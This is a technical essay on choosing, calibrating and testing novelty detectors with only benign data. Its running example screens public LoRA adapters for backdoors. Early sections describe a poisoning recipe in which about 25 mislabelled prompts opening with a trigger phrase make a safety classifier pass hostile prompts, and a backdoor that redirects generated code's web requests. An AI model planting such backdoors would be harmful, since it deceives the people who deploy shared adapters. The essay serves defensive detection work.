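# Choosing and testing a novelty detector when only benign examples exist

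## Choosing a detector before any attack has been seen

A novelty detector is a program that is fitted only to benign examples and scores how unusual each new case is. People use one to find problems such as card fraud, cracks in factory parts and network intrusions, when benign examples are plentiful and bad ones are rare, unknown or not yet invented. The shortage of bad examples also makes it hard to choose a detector, because nobody can check beforehand how many bad cases it would catch.

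Suppose an organisation screens LoRA adapters from a public repository before its staff may use them. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of weight changes that fine-tunes a large model and is distributed separately from it. For example, an adapter might turn a general chat model into a filter for hostile prompts. The organisation has several hundred adapters that it trusts and none that it knows are malicious. Its engineers have built five candidate detectors, each with a different combination of algorithm, features and settings, and must choose one to install.

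There is reason to worry about backdoors in shared adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community-uploaded adapters and that users often deploy them after a quick sanity check at most. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues point out that people are also more willing to try a stranger's adapter than a stranger's whole model, because trying an adapter takes almost no effort.

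The danger is a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training data. Lelle did this to an adapter that sorts prompts into hostile and benign. The doctored examples were hostile prompts that opened with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". With 25 of them added to 546 ordinary examples, the adapter classified as benign every hostile test prompt that opened with the phrase, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts was the same as without poisoning. With ten, the phrase had no effect, so a poisoned model may have no working backdoor.

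TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, concentrated on inspecting models after training, because the training data is usually unavailable and testing a model's behaviour reveals a backdoor only if a test input happens to contain the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

The documented malicious uploads in public repositories can be of little use for choosing a detector. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3,273,389 model repositories and found five malicious models; the main campaign had hidden a Windows trojan at the end of the model files. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes a repository of supposed LoRA weights whose files ran shell commands on loading. Both cases are malware attached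 to a file, which is a job for a file scanner, and they don't show an engineer what a backdoor looks like in the weights.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

A novelty score can be as simple as the number of standard deviations by which a measurement exceeds its benign average. One of the measurements in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) is the largest singular value of an adapter's weight change, which is roughly the strength of the change in its strongest direction. Across the paper's bank of 400 benign adapters, this value averages 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.8. One poisoned adapter had a value of 8.5, so its score is (8.5 − 4.2) / 1.8, or about 2.4. The detector flags any case whose score exceeds a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 2 would catch this adapter but a threshold of 3 would miss it.

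The false positive rate and the detection rate describe how the detector behaves at its threshold. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a large language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. The backdoor made generated code send its web requests to a different host. At a threshold of 50, the language model flagged 7 of 320 clean models (a false positive rate of 2.2%) and 40 of 47 backdoored ones (a detection rate of 85%).

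AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Bulut's reviewer reached 0.968, which means that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one about 97% of the time.

### Three decisions that need evidence

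If the engineers had labelled examples of both malicious and benign adapters, choosing a detector would be routine. They would set aside some of each, run all five candidates on them, keep the one with the highest AUROC, and measure its two rates on a further batch.

Without malicious adapters, an engineer cannot compare detectors by AUROC or detection rate, because both are calculated from attacks. The false positive rate can still be measured, but it doesn't show which detector is best. An engineer can set any detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign adapters, even if the detector only generates random numbers. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, Fung, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call the missing examples "a major roadblock" to deployment and replace them with synthetic attacks, which they make by altering benign cases.

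The engineers have to decide which candidate to install, where to set its threshold, and what performance to promise the people who will rely on it. Evidence for one of these decisions does not carry over to the next. Bulut also tried a plain novelty score, which measures how far the top entry on the summary page departs from 22 clean reference models. The score ranked models respectably, with an AUROC of 0.838, but it caught none of the 47 backdoored models at the threshold Bulut had fixed, which was the lowest value that flagged no clean model during development.

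Lelle's results show the same gap. One statistic of the weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at each of the three adapter ranks in the study (the rank limits how complex a weight change the adapter can hold). But the threshold that worked at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32, which AUROC alone would not have revealed.

The promise covers both false alarms and detection. An organisation can support a claim about false alarms using only benign adapters, within limits that depend on how many it has held out. To support a claim about detection, it has to test the detector on attacks, and the claim then holds only for attacks like those in the test.

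### Four roles for the data

Each decision calls for data that has not already served another purpose.

| Data | What it contains | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Benign training set | Trusted adapters | What counts as usual |
| Calibration set | Other trusted adapters | The threshold |
| Selection set | Further trusted adapters, plus synthetic attacks | Which candidate to install |
| Final test set | Benign cases and attacks that influenced no choice, scored once | What performance to promise |

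Calibrating a detector on its own training set can make the threshold too low. For example, one of the detectors that Fung and colleagues use scores an image by its distance to its three nearest neighbours in a bank of normal images. An image from the bank is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so images in the bank score lower than new benign images. A threshold based on their scores will therefore cause more false alarms than intended.

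Overlap between the reference bank and the test set is easy to miss. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe 500 adapters, 100 poisoned and 400 benign, and use all 400 benign ones as the bank that defines what is normal. The 50 benign adapters in their held-out test must therefore come either from that bank or from outside the 500. If they come from the bank, the effect on the results is probably small for a detector that simply averages over the 400 adapters, but it would not be small for a nearest-neighbour detector.

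Using the calibration set to choose the detector as well introduces a subtler bias. A candidate can win because the benign cases in that set happened to score low on it, and a threshold set on the same cases will then be too low for new benign cases.

The most tempting shortcut, reporting the winner's result on the selection set, can overstate its detection rate. Suppose ten candidates each catch half of all attacks and are compared on 20 synthetic attacks. If their hits are independent, the best of the ten will catch about 13 of the 20 on average. The engineers would then promise a detection rate of about two thirds, when the true rate is one half and any of the other candidates would have done equally well.

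Bulut's procedure avoids this. Bulut developed the summary page using a development set with a known backdoor, and sets those results aside as "optimistically biased". Bulut fixed the prompt, thresholds and success criteria before training the test models with new random seeds and new trigger phrases, and ran the experiment once.

### How attacks leak into a detector fitted to benign data

A detector trained only on benign data can still be tuned to known attacks, because people may use their knowledge of those attacks to choose its features, settings and threshold. Its performance on those attacks is then weak evidence of how well it would detect others.

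Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues document how assumptions about attacks and examples of poisoned adapters shaped their detector, which compares every adapter with a benign bank and flags those "that deviate from normal patterns". They based its five features on the hypothesis that a backdoor is a simple mapping from trigger to response and so should concentrate the weight change in a few directions. They examined layer 21 of the model because benign and backdoored cases separated especially well there. A later version of the paper reports a separability score of 0.79 at layer 21, compared with 0.07 at layer 9. They set the weight of each feature with a logistic regression on labelled poisoned and benign adapters. The threshold rule also needs poisoned adapters. If the two groups' scores don't overlap, the threshold is the highest benign score plus a quarter of the gap between the groups.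 If they overlap, the rule chooses the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate.

The detector classified 97% of the test adapters correctly, including 49 of 50 benign and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as those used for tuning, so the figure is informative about those two kinds. But the organisation in the example could have copied only the hypothesis about features, because it has no poisoned adapters with which to choose the layer, fit the weights or set the threshold.

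Settings alone can change which detector looks best. In *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) trained every detector on normal data only, sampling up to 100 configurations of each per data set. They then chose among the configurations in two ways. The first used a validation set containing half of the known anomalies. The second used no anomalies, taking default settings for the older methods and, for the deep networks, whichever configuration gave normal data the lowest scores. On images where the anomaly lies in the meaning, such as an aeroplane among birds, a generative network called fmGAN ranked first by a wide margin when configurations were chosen with anomalies and last when they were chosen without. The rule for choosing without anomalies is crude and may explain some of the drop, but fmGAN's lead still depended on having anomalies for validation,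 even though it had trained on none. The team suspects that with enough anomalies for validation the task approaches ordinary supervised classification, "with hyper-parameters playing the role of parameters".

The leak can be larger still for detectors that train on normal data plus artificial anomalies. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) tested three such detectors on 420 image tasks in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*. In one example, where the test anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained with flipped images as its artificial anomalies reached an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained with images that had a patch cut out reached 0.67. A researcher who tries both and reports the better one has used the test anomalies to pick the training data. Yoo and colleagues found published work that changed its artificial anomalies from one data set to the next without justification.

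Other fields have the same problem. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) objects to the "sensitivity analysis" in which researchers try many settings against the test labels and keep the best, and classes it as label leakage. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are "not truly unsupervised", since labels influenced their settings. *PaAno* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, attributes "an illusion of effectiveness" to tuning thresholds after the fact and to a lenient scoring rule. It chose its own settings on a labelled tuning split, which is a fair way to compare methods on a benchmark but can't be done without labels.

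The same problem arises when a detector flags network connections, as in the KDD Cup 99 intrusion records that Škvára and colleagues include, or a model's inputs and the internal activity behind its outputs. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) assume that the defender has a small trusted set and doesn't know what anomalies will come. Yet for image classifiers they prefer one way of combining scores because it "performs better", and they can only show that by testing on anomalies.

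Engineers who use the published work on backdoors will build a better detector than those who ignore it. But testing the detector on attacks they had in mind when designing it cannot replace testing it on new ones. The organisation therefore needs to record which attacks its engineers had in mind when they chose each feature, setting and threshold.

An untouched final test set does not remove the difficulty. Bulut had one, but the summary page had been designed around a single backdoor, the redirect to another host. The reviewer caught 40 of 47 of those and 14 of 16 redirects to a destination that had played no part in the design. It caught none of the 12 models that changed a single character of the host name. It caught 2 of 16 models with harmful rules that a different language model had proposed, though Bulut considers this group too small for a conclusion. It also caught none of 48 backdoored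 LoRA adapters. Half of the summary page was blank for them because that half covers a part of the network that those adapters leave unchanged. The same reviewer flagged 41 of the 48 when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs instead, so the backdoors were detectable.

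## Held-out benign data: the threshold and the false alarm rate

The organisation can set its threshold using only the calibration set, once it has decided what share of benign adapters it can tolerate flagging by mistake.

### Setting the threshold

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Score n held-out benign cases with the finished detector.
2. Choose a target false positive rate, a.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up to a whole number.
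4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold. From then on, flag every case that scores above it.

Suppose the organisation holds out 400 adapters and chooses a target false alarm rate of 1%. Then (400 + 1) × 0.99 = 396.99, which rounds up to k = 397, so the threshold is the 397th lowest score. Three of the 400 adapters score above it.

This works because a new benign adapter from the same source, ranked together with the 400, is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top four, which has a probability of 4/401, or just under 1%. Setting the threshold at the 396th score, because 396 is 99% of 400, would leave five places above it and give a false alarm rate of 5/401, or about 1.25%.

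Statisticians often express the same rule as a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give each new case a conformal p-value. When high scores mean unusual cases, the formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the case if p is no greater than a. If three of the 400 calibration adapters score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/401, or 0.00998, and the detector flags it. If four do, p is 5/401, or 0.0125, and the adapter passes. These are the same decisions as before, but a p-value is easier to interpret than a raw score because it has the same meaning for every detector.

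A target false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases. With fewer, even the most extreme new case has a p-value of 1/(n + 1), which is above 1%, so the detector can never flag anything.

The procedure assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new benign case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector. Independent random draws from a single population are exchangeable, but adapters from different years or groups of authors may not be. Calibrating on the detector's own training set would also break the assumption.

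### How far the actual rate can stray from the target

The 1% is an average over all calibration sets the organisation might have drawn, but the organisation will draw only one. If that set contains too few high scores, the threshold will be too low for as long as it is in use.

Bates and colleagues show that, when scores never tie, the actual false positive rate exactly follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)a rounded down. This is because only the ranks of the scores matter, so one can treat the scores as random numbers between 0 and 1, and the false positive rate is then the share of that range above the k-th lowest score. The result is older than machine learning, and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) connects it to work on "tolerance regions" from the 1940s.

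With 400 calibration adapters and a 1% target, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta(4, 397) distribution, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. About 43% of calibration sets give an actual rate above 1%, 15% give a rate above 1.5%, and 4% give a rate above 2%. Using four times as many adapters (1,600) only halves the standard deviation, to 0.25 points. With the minimum of 99 adapters, the standard deviation is 1 point, as large as the target.

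Scores do tie in practice. Bulut's language-model reviewer, for instance, gave 309 clean models a score of 2 and another 414 a score of 3. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), ties can make the false positive rate lower than the Beta distribution indicates, but not higher.

An organisation that wants to be 95% sure that its false alarm rate is below 1% needs a stricter threshold. With 400 calibration adapters, it has to set the threshold at the highest calibration score. The probability that more than 1% of benign adapters would exceed that score is 0.99^400, or 1.8%. For the second-highest score, the probability is 9%. The stricter threshold flags only one benign adapter in 401 on average, but it may well miss attacks that the ordinary threshold would catch.

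These calculations hold for a target the engineers fix in advance. If they try several thresholds and then pick one, they need a bound that covers all of them at once. Bates and colleagues build one by raising the p-values. With 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, becomes 0.0046.

Some research on backdoors uses a simpler rule and sets the threshold at the highest score among a few clean models. The false positive rate on those models is zero by construction, but the expected rate on new ones is 1/(n + 1), by the ranking argument. Lelle set the threshold for rank-16 adapters at the highest score among four clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of exceeding it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which describes a method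 for recovering triggers from a model's weights, used the same rule on three base models. The threshold for one of them was set from a single held-out clean model, so its expected false positive rate is one half.

Bulut also set the thresholds for four scripts that score the summary page so that they gave no false alarms during development. On 320 new clean models, two still flagged none and another flagged one. The fourth, which looks for unexpected words in host names and paths, flagged 26, or 8%.

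### How little a clean record proves

The calibration adapters cannot be used to check the threshold, because the procedure ensures that exactly three of the 400 exceed it (if there are no ties). Checking it requires additional benign adapters, usually more than people expect.

Suppose the detector flags none of 50 further benign adapters. If its actual false positive rate were 5.8%, this would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.942^50 is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence (the one-sided 95% upper bound), but it does not rule out 3% or 4%. The revised version of *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for each of three model families.

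With no false alarms in n cases, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. To bring the bound down to 1%, the organisation would need 299 benign adapters with no false alarms, or 473 with at most one.

Bulut planned the test of the language-model reviewer around such a bound, aiming to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate was below 5%. With 320 clean models, that allows at most nine false alarms, because a tenth would raise the upper bound to 5.2%. The reviewer raised seven, which met the standard with an upper bound of 4.07%.

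### Why most flags may be false

Even an accurately measured false alarm rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose the organisation screens 10,000 adapters, of which ten are malicious, with a detector that catches 90% of malicious adapters and flags 1% of benign ones. It will flag nine malicious adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 benign ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. If an engineer needs two hours to investigate each flag, the team will spend more than 200 hours to find nine malicious adapters.

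Ten in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true proportion could be far lower. If backdoors were as rare as the malware in Düzgün's scan (five models in about 3.3 million repositories), a 1% false positive rate would produce more than 6,500 false flags for every malicious model.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on what happens after a flag. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a system that looks for backdoors in classifiers and automatically removes what it finds. It raised false alarms on 12 of 48 benign models, but the unnecessary repairs reduced those models' accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points on average, and never by more than 4.7. A 25% false alarm rate may be tolerable when the repairs do so little damage, but it would not be if each flag led to a manual investigation or an accusation against the adapter's author.

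Half of the flags in the example would be genuine if the false positive rate fell to 0.09%. Setting a threshold for that rate with the formula requires at least 1,109 calibration adapters. Confirming the rate would then take more than 3,300 further benign adapters, with none of them flagged.

The organisation could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m new cases and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q / m, where q is the chosen limit. It then flags the cases with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q, again on average over calibration sets.

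The procedure still needs many calibration adapters. With 10,000 new adapters and a limit of 10%, it can flag ten adapters only if their p-values are all 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration adapters. With 400 calibration adapters, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0025, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 250 of the new adapters have that p-value.

Combining the p-values also requires care, for example when an engineer tests whether a batch contains any malicious adapter. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values are dependent because an unlucky calibration set distorts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three new cases for every calibration case, a test meant to give a false alarm on 5% of benign batches gives one on about 20%. They also derive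 a correction for this dependence.

### Keeping related cases together

So far each adapter has counted as a separate piece of evidence. In a real repository, one author may upload thirty adapters, and hundreds may come from the same dataset, base model or training script. Adapters that share an origin tend to have similar scores.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, use pupils in classrooms to explain the problem. Pupils in one class resemble each other more than they resemble pupils elsewhere, so a pupil from a new class is not exchangeable with pupils from the classes already sampled, and the ordinary threshold loses its guarantee. It also loses its guarantee for an adapter from a new author, which is not exchangeable with adapters from the authors already sampled.

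The first fix is to split the data by author, so that all of an author's adapters go into the same set. If some are in the training set and others in the calibration set, the calibration adapters will get lower novelty scores than adapters from an unseen author would, and the threshold will be too low for unseen authors.

Even the random seed, which determines a training run's random choices, can define a group. Lelle trained adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how unevenly the weight change was distributed across the model's parts. In units of 0.00001, adapters scored between 5.73 and 6.00 with seed 1, between 6.14 and 6.38 with seed 2, and between 6.23 and 6.42 with seed 42. Each range includes both clean and poisoned adapters, so the seed affected the score more than the poisoning did. A threshold based on seed 1 alone would flag every adapter from the other two seeds.

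Lee and colleagues adapt the threshold to grouped data by weighting every group equally. Each of the K calibration groups receives a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its members. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new group. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − a. If the groups are exchangeable, and so are the cases within each group, the false positive rate for a case from a new group is, on average, at most a.

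With this method, the number of groups limits how low the target can be. A 1% target requires at least 99 groups, however many adapters each contains. If the organisation's 400 calibration adapters come from 20 authors, the imaginary score has a weight of 1/21, or 4.8%, and no finite threshold can meet a lower target.

A simpler option, reviewed in *Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to draw one case at random from each group and apply the ordinary procedure. This discards most of the data and still needs 99 groups for a 1% target. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a few observations from the new group are already available, such as when an organisation has vetted three adapters from an author and wants to judge the fourth.

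Grouping also weakens confidence bounds. Suppose 50 adapters from five authors produce no false alarms. If each author's adapters always pass or fail together, they amount to only five observations, and the upper bound on the false alarm rate is 45% instead of 5.8%. Real adapters from one author are rarely that similar, so the right figure lies between the two.

In Bulut's false-alarm test, each of the 320 clean models had its own random seed and training data. Other models in the study shared seeds, so Bulut calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole seeds. But all 320 clean models came from one base model, one task generator and one set of training settings. The 4.07% bound therefore applies to further models from that recipe, and the 320 models count as a single group when used as evidence about other recipes.

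The organisation should therefore decide which kind of new adapter matters most. If it expects adapters from unfamiliar authors, it should split its trusted adapters by author. If it expects adapters built on new base models, it should split them by base model. If all its trusted adapters were built on the same base model, it has no evidence about false alarms on any other.

### Benign novelty

Many unusual adapters are harmless. An adapter may be unusual because it was trained for a new task or a rare language, or with a new training recipe. It may also be faulty without having been attacked. A detector that flags these adapters is working as designed, but for someone looking for backdoors they are all false alarms.

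Changing one training setting can cause false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measured its detector's false alarm rate on models from a single training recipe. When the detector then scored six clean models from a run with varied settings, it flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step, so it affects the overall size of the weight change. Rescaling every model's weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The correction makes sense, but even if the six clean models had been a fresh test of the rescaled detector, zero false alarms among them would leave an upper bound of 39% on the false alarm rate.

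Lelle's false alarms on rank-32 adapters are easier to prevent, because each adapter comes with a file that lists its rank and the organisation can set a separate threshold for each rank. The person doing the screening, however, often doesn't know an adapter's learning rate or training data.

Other kinds of data have the same difficulty. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs*, give the example of a person whose social circle grows. The new contacts are normal, but they don't fit the pattern the detector learned, so it flags them.

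The way an organisation collects trusted examples may create such a mismatch. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) points out that reference cases chosen because they are certain to be benign can differ from the benign cases that turn up later. For example, trusted adapters probably come from well-known authors, perform common tasks and follow standard recipes, while the adapters that staff want to try may come from anyone. The calibration set would then contain too little benign variety, and the threshold would be too low.

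If the mismatch is a matter of proportions, weighting can correct it. Suppose that 10% of the calibration adapters are for coding, compared with 40% of the benign adapters that staff submit. Each coding adapter in the calibration set then gets a weight of 4, every other adapter gets a weight of two thirds, and the p-value uses weighted counts instead of plain ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, a software package that does this. The method works only if every kind of benign case that may arrive also occurs in the calibration population. For example, weighting cannot correct for missing coding adapters if the organisation has no trusted ones to include.

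Weighting also rests on two premises that *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes as "unverifiable": the weights are right, and the calibration set and the new population differ only in how common each group is. In the example, the second premise means that the coding adapters staff submit must score like the coding adapters in the calibration set. The paper offers a partial test that requires a small labelled sample from the new population. The organisation would take a small sample of submitted adapters that it has established to be benign and compare their scores with the weighted calibration scores. A large gap between the two distributions would show that at least one premise is false, but a small gap would not prove that both are true.

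### Reporting false alarms by subgroup

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a detector flags four of 400 benign adapters, and all four are among the 20 trained on text in languages other than English. The overall rate is 1%, but the rate for those 20 is 20%. Staff who work in other languages would soon stop trusting the detector.

The organisation should therefore report the number of false alarms and the number of adapters for each task, base model, rank and source. It can also measure benign novelty directly by leaving out one whole group at a time, such as every adapter from one training script. The engineers would fit and calibrate the detector on the remaining groups, then count how many of the left-out adapters it flags.

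Bulut reported several benign subgroups separately, including some designed to resemble the attack. The backdoor redirected web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid", so two groups of 320 clean models were trained on answers containing such addresses, but only for tasks that asked for them. The reviewer flagged two models in one group and three in the other, fewer than the seven it flagged among ordinary clean models. Bulut warns against reading too much into this, because the word "invalid" appeared on only 2 of the 736 summary pages for models of this kind, so the reviewer rarely saw the resemblance.

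Another subgroup had 16 models with a hidden but harmless rule, such as renaming a variable whenever a certain phrase appeared. The reviewer flagged none of them, which is encouraging, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 21%.

Small subgroups are the main obstacle to this kind of reporting. *LoRA as Oracle* tested 12 benign models per dataset and found fewer false alarms on datasets with many classes. But even with no false alarms in 12 models, the upper bound on a dataset's false alarm rate would be 22%.

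The same shortage limits how many separate thresholds an organisation can set. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each homogeneous subgroup, among the remedies for grouped data. Each subgroup then needs 99 calibration cases for a 1% target. If the organisation divided its 400 adapters equally among eight tasks, it would have 50 for each, and the lowest possible target would be about 2%.

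### The detection rate

The threshold, the Beta distribution and the confidence bounds depend only on benign scores, so they provide no information about the detection rate. The benign results would be the same whether all malicious adapters scored above the threshold or all scored below it.

A detector can describe benign data very accurately and still miss faults. Kunte, Cornelis and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection*, discuss this problem for detectors that learn to reconstruct the sound inside a healthy car and flag whatever they reconstruct badly. They write that a low error on new healthy recordings is desirable but does not indicate the error on faulty ones. A detector that reconstructed every sound perfectly, including the faults, would have the best possible score on healthy data and would detect nothing.

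*RankShift* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in categorical data, shows how much detection can vary when false alarms are controlled. It tests the method on three collections of computer logs with known anomalies, at a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Log collection | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| HDFS | 4.1% | 100% |
| BGL | 3.8% | 76% |
| Thunderbird | 4.6% | 21% |

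The false positive rates are all close to the target, so they don't distinguish the collection where the method caught every anomaly from the one where it missed nearly four fifths. The AUROC on Thunderbird was 0.983, but the detection rate fell to 2.4% at a target false positive rate of 1%.

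## Ranking candidate detectors without any attacks

Detectors with equal false positive rates can catch completely different attacks.

Suppose the engineers summarise each adapter by two measurements, x and y. Among benign adapters, the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Detector A flags an adapter if x is above 2.576 or below −2.576, and detector B applies the same limits to y. Each detector flags 1% of benign adapters.

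Suppose a backdoor raises x by 4 and leaves y unchanged. Detector A catches 92% of the backdoored adapters, because it misses only those whose x is at least 1.424 standard deviations below the new average of 4. Detector B catches 1%, which is no better than chance. The AUROC is 0.995 for A and 0.5 for B. If the backdoor raises y instead, the two detectors swap results.

The benign adapters are the same in both scenarios, so a selection rule that uses only them will choose the same detector in both. In one of the scenarios, that detector will catch 1% of attacks. Collecting more benign adapters wouldn't help, because the engineers would only confirm what they already know about x and y.

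### No detector beats chance against every attack

Detector C uses both measurements. It flags an adapter if the point (x, y) is more than 3.035 from the origin, which again happens for 1% of benign adapters. It catches 87% of the backdoored adapters in either scenario. Benign adapters become steadily rarer with distance from the origin, so C ranks adapters exactly as a perfect model of the benign data would.

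C also fails against some attacks. Suppose every malicious adapter has y = 0 and a positive x, and the values of x have the same distribution as the benign adapters' distances from the origin. The malicious adapters all lie in the same direction from the origin, while the benign ones lie in all directions. C ignores direction and uses only distance, so it flags 1% of each group.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every detector is no better than chance against some attacks. A detector reduces each case to one score, and many different cases share the same score, so one can construct attacks whose scores have the same distribution as those of benign cases. The detection rate for those attacks equals the false positive rate at every threshold, even if the detector's maker knows the benign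 distribution exactly. The proof doesn't show that anyone will mount such an attack, but it does mean that a comparison of detectors has to specify the attacks of interest.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask whether enough benign data could make up for the missing attacks. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given more and more benign examples, approaches the lowest error its class of detectors allows. The same procedure must do so for every pairing of benign and attack distributions under consideration. If every pairing is allowed, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of detectors. Even if benign and malicious cases never overlap, detection is often not learnable. With fully connected neural networks, for example, it is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They advise that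 "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". Fang and Li (2024) prove further impossibility theorems for commonly used evaluation metrics.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions, such as a gap of known width between all attacks and all benign cases. The engineers can then use a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every adapter within that distance of a trusted one and flags the rest. It misses no attacks, and its false alarms become rarer as the collection of trusted adapters grows. But benign adapters cannot show whether the gap exists, because that depends on how far a backdoor moves the measurements.

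### Error on held-out benign data

When people have no attacks to test on, they choose detectors using internal criteria, which are measures calculated only from the data and the detectors' scores. Each criterion relies on an assumption about attacks, even if it is unstated.

When detectors reconstruct or forecast their input, engineers usually keep the candidate with the lowest error on held-out benign data. This assumes that a better fit to benign data also means a wider gap between benign and malicious cases.

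Choosing the model with the lowest error on benign data worked badly for the car sounds that Kunte and colleagues studied. They trained 28 autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then rebuild it) on healthy sounds and tested them on five kinds of fault. The network with the lowest error on held-out healthy sounds had an AUROC of 0.53. The average for all 28 was 0.74, and the best reached 0.88. Picking a network at random would therefore have been much better on average. The network with the lowest error was one of the shallowest and compressed the sound least, so it probably rebuilt the faults almost as well as the healthy sounds.

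The criterion works better for deciding when to stop training a given detector. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images*, saved each detector at regular intervals during training and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out normal images. Compared with keeping the last version, this raised the average AUROC of six of the seven detectors by between 0.01 and 0.06 and made no difference to the seventh. Each comparison was between versions of one network, whereas Kunte and colleagues compared networks that differed in how much they compress. Using abnormal images as well to choose the version sometimes gave much better results, raising one detector's average AUROC from 0.669 to 0.875.

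Detectors that estimate how probable each case is can also be ranked by the likelihood they assign to held-out benign data. Zhang and colleagues discuss a well-known failure in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. Detection is then worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the models' estimates, and they show that a model can fail this way despite a good likelihood on held-out data.

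Particle physicists have the same difficulty when they train anomaly detectors on known processes to find unknown ones. *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls some settings "untunable" because data on known processes provide no clear measure of how well a detector will separate new processes from known ones. Physicists typically fix these settings at the start of an analysis, based on the size and properties of the dataset.

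### How tightly a detector encloses the benign data

Another approach is to measure how much of the space of possible cases a detector has to accept in order to pass nearly all benign ones. Let s(x) be a score that is high for usual cases, the reverse of a novelty score. Let Vol(s ≥ u) be the volume of the region where the score is at least u, and let P(s ≥ u) be the share of benign cases in that region. The mass-volume curve is

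MV(α) = the smallest Vol(s ≥ u) for which P(s ≥ u) ≥ α

and the excess-mass curve is

EM(t) = the largest value, over all u, of P(s ≥ u) − t × Vol(s ≥ u).

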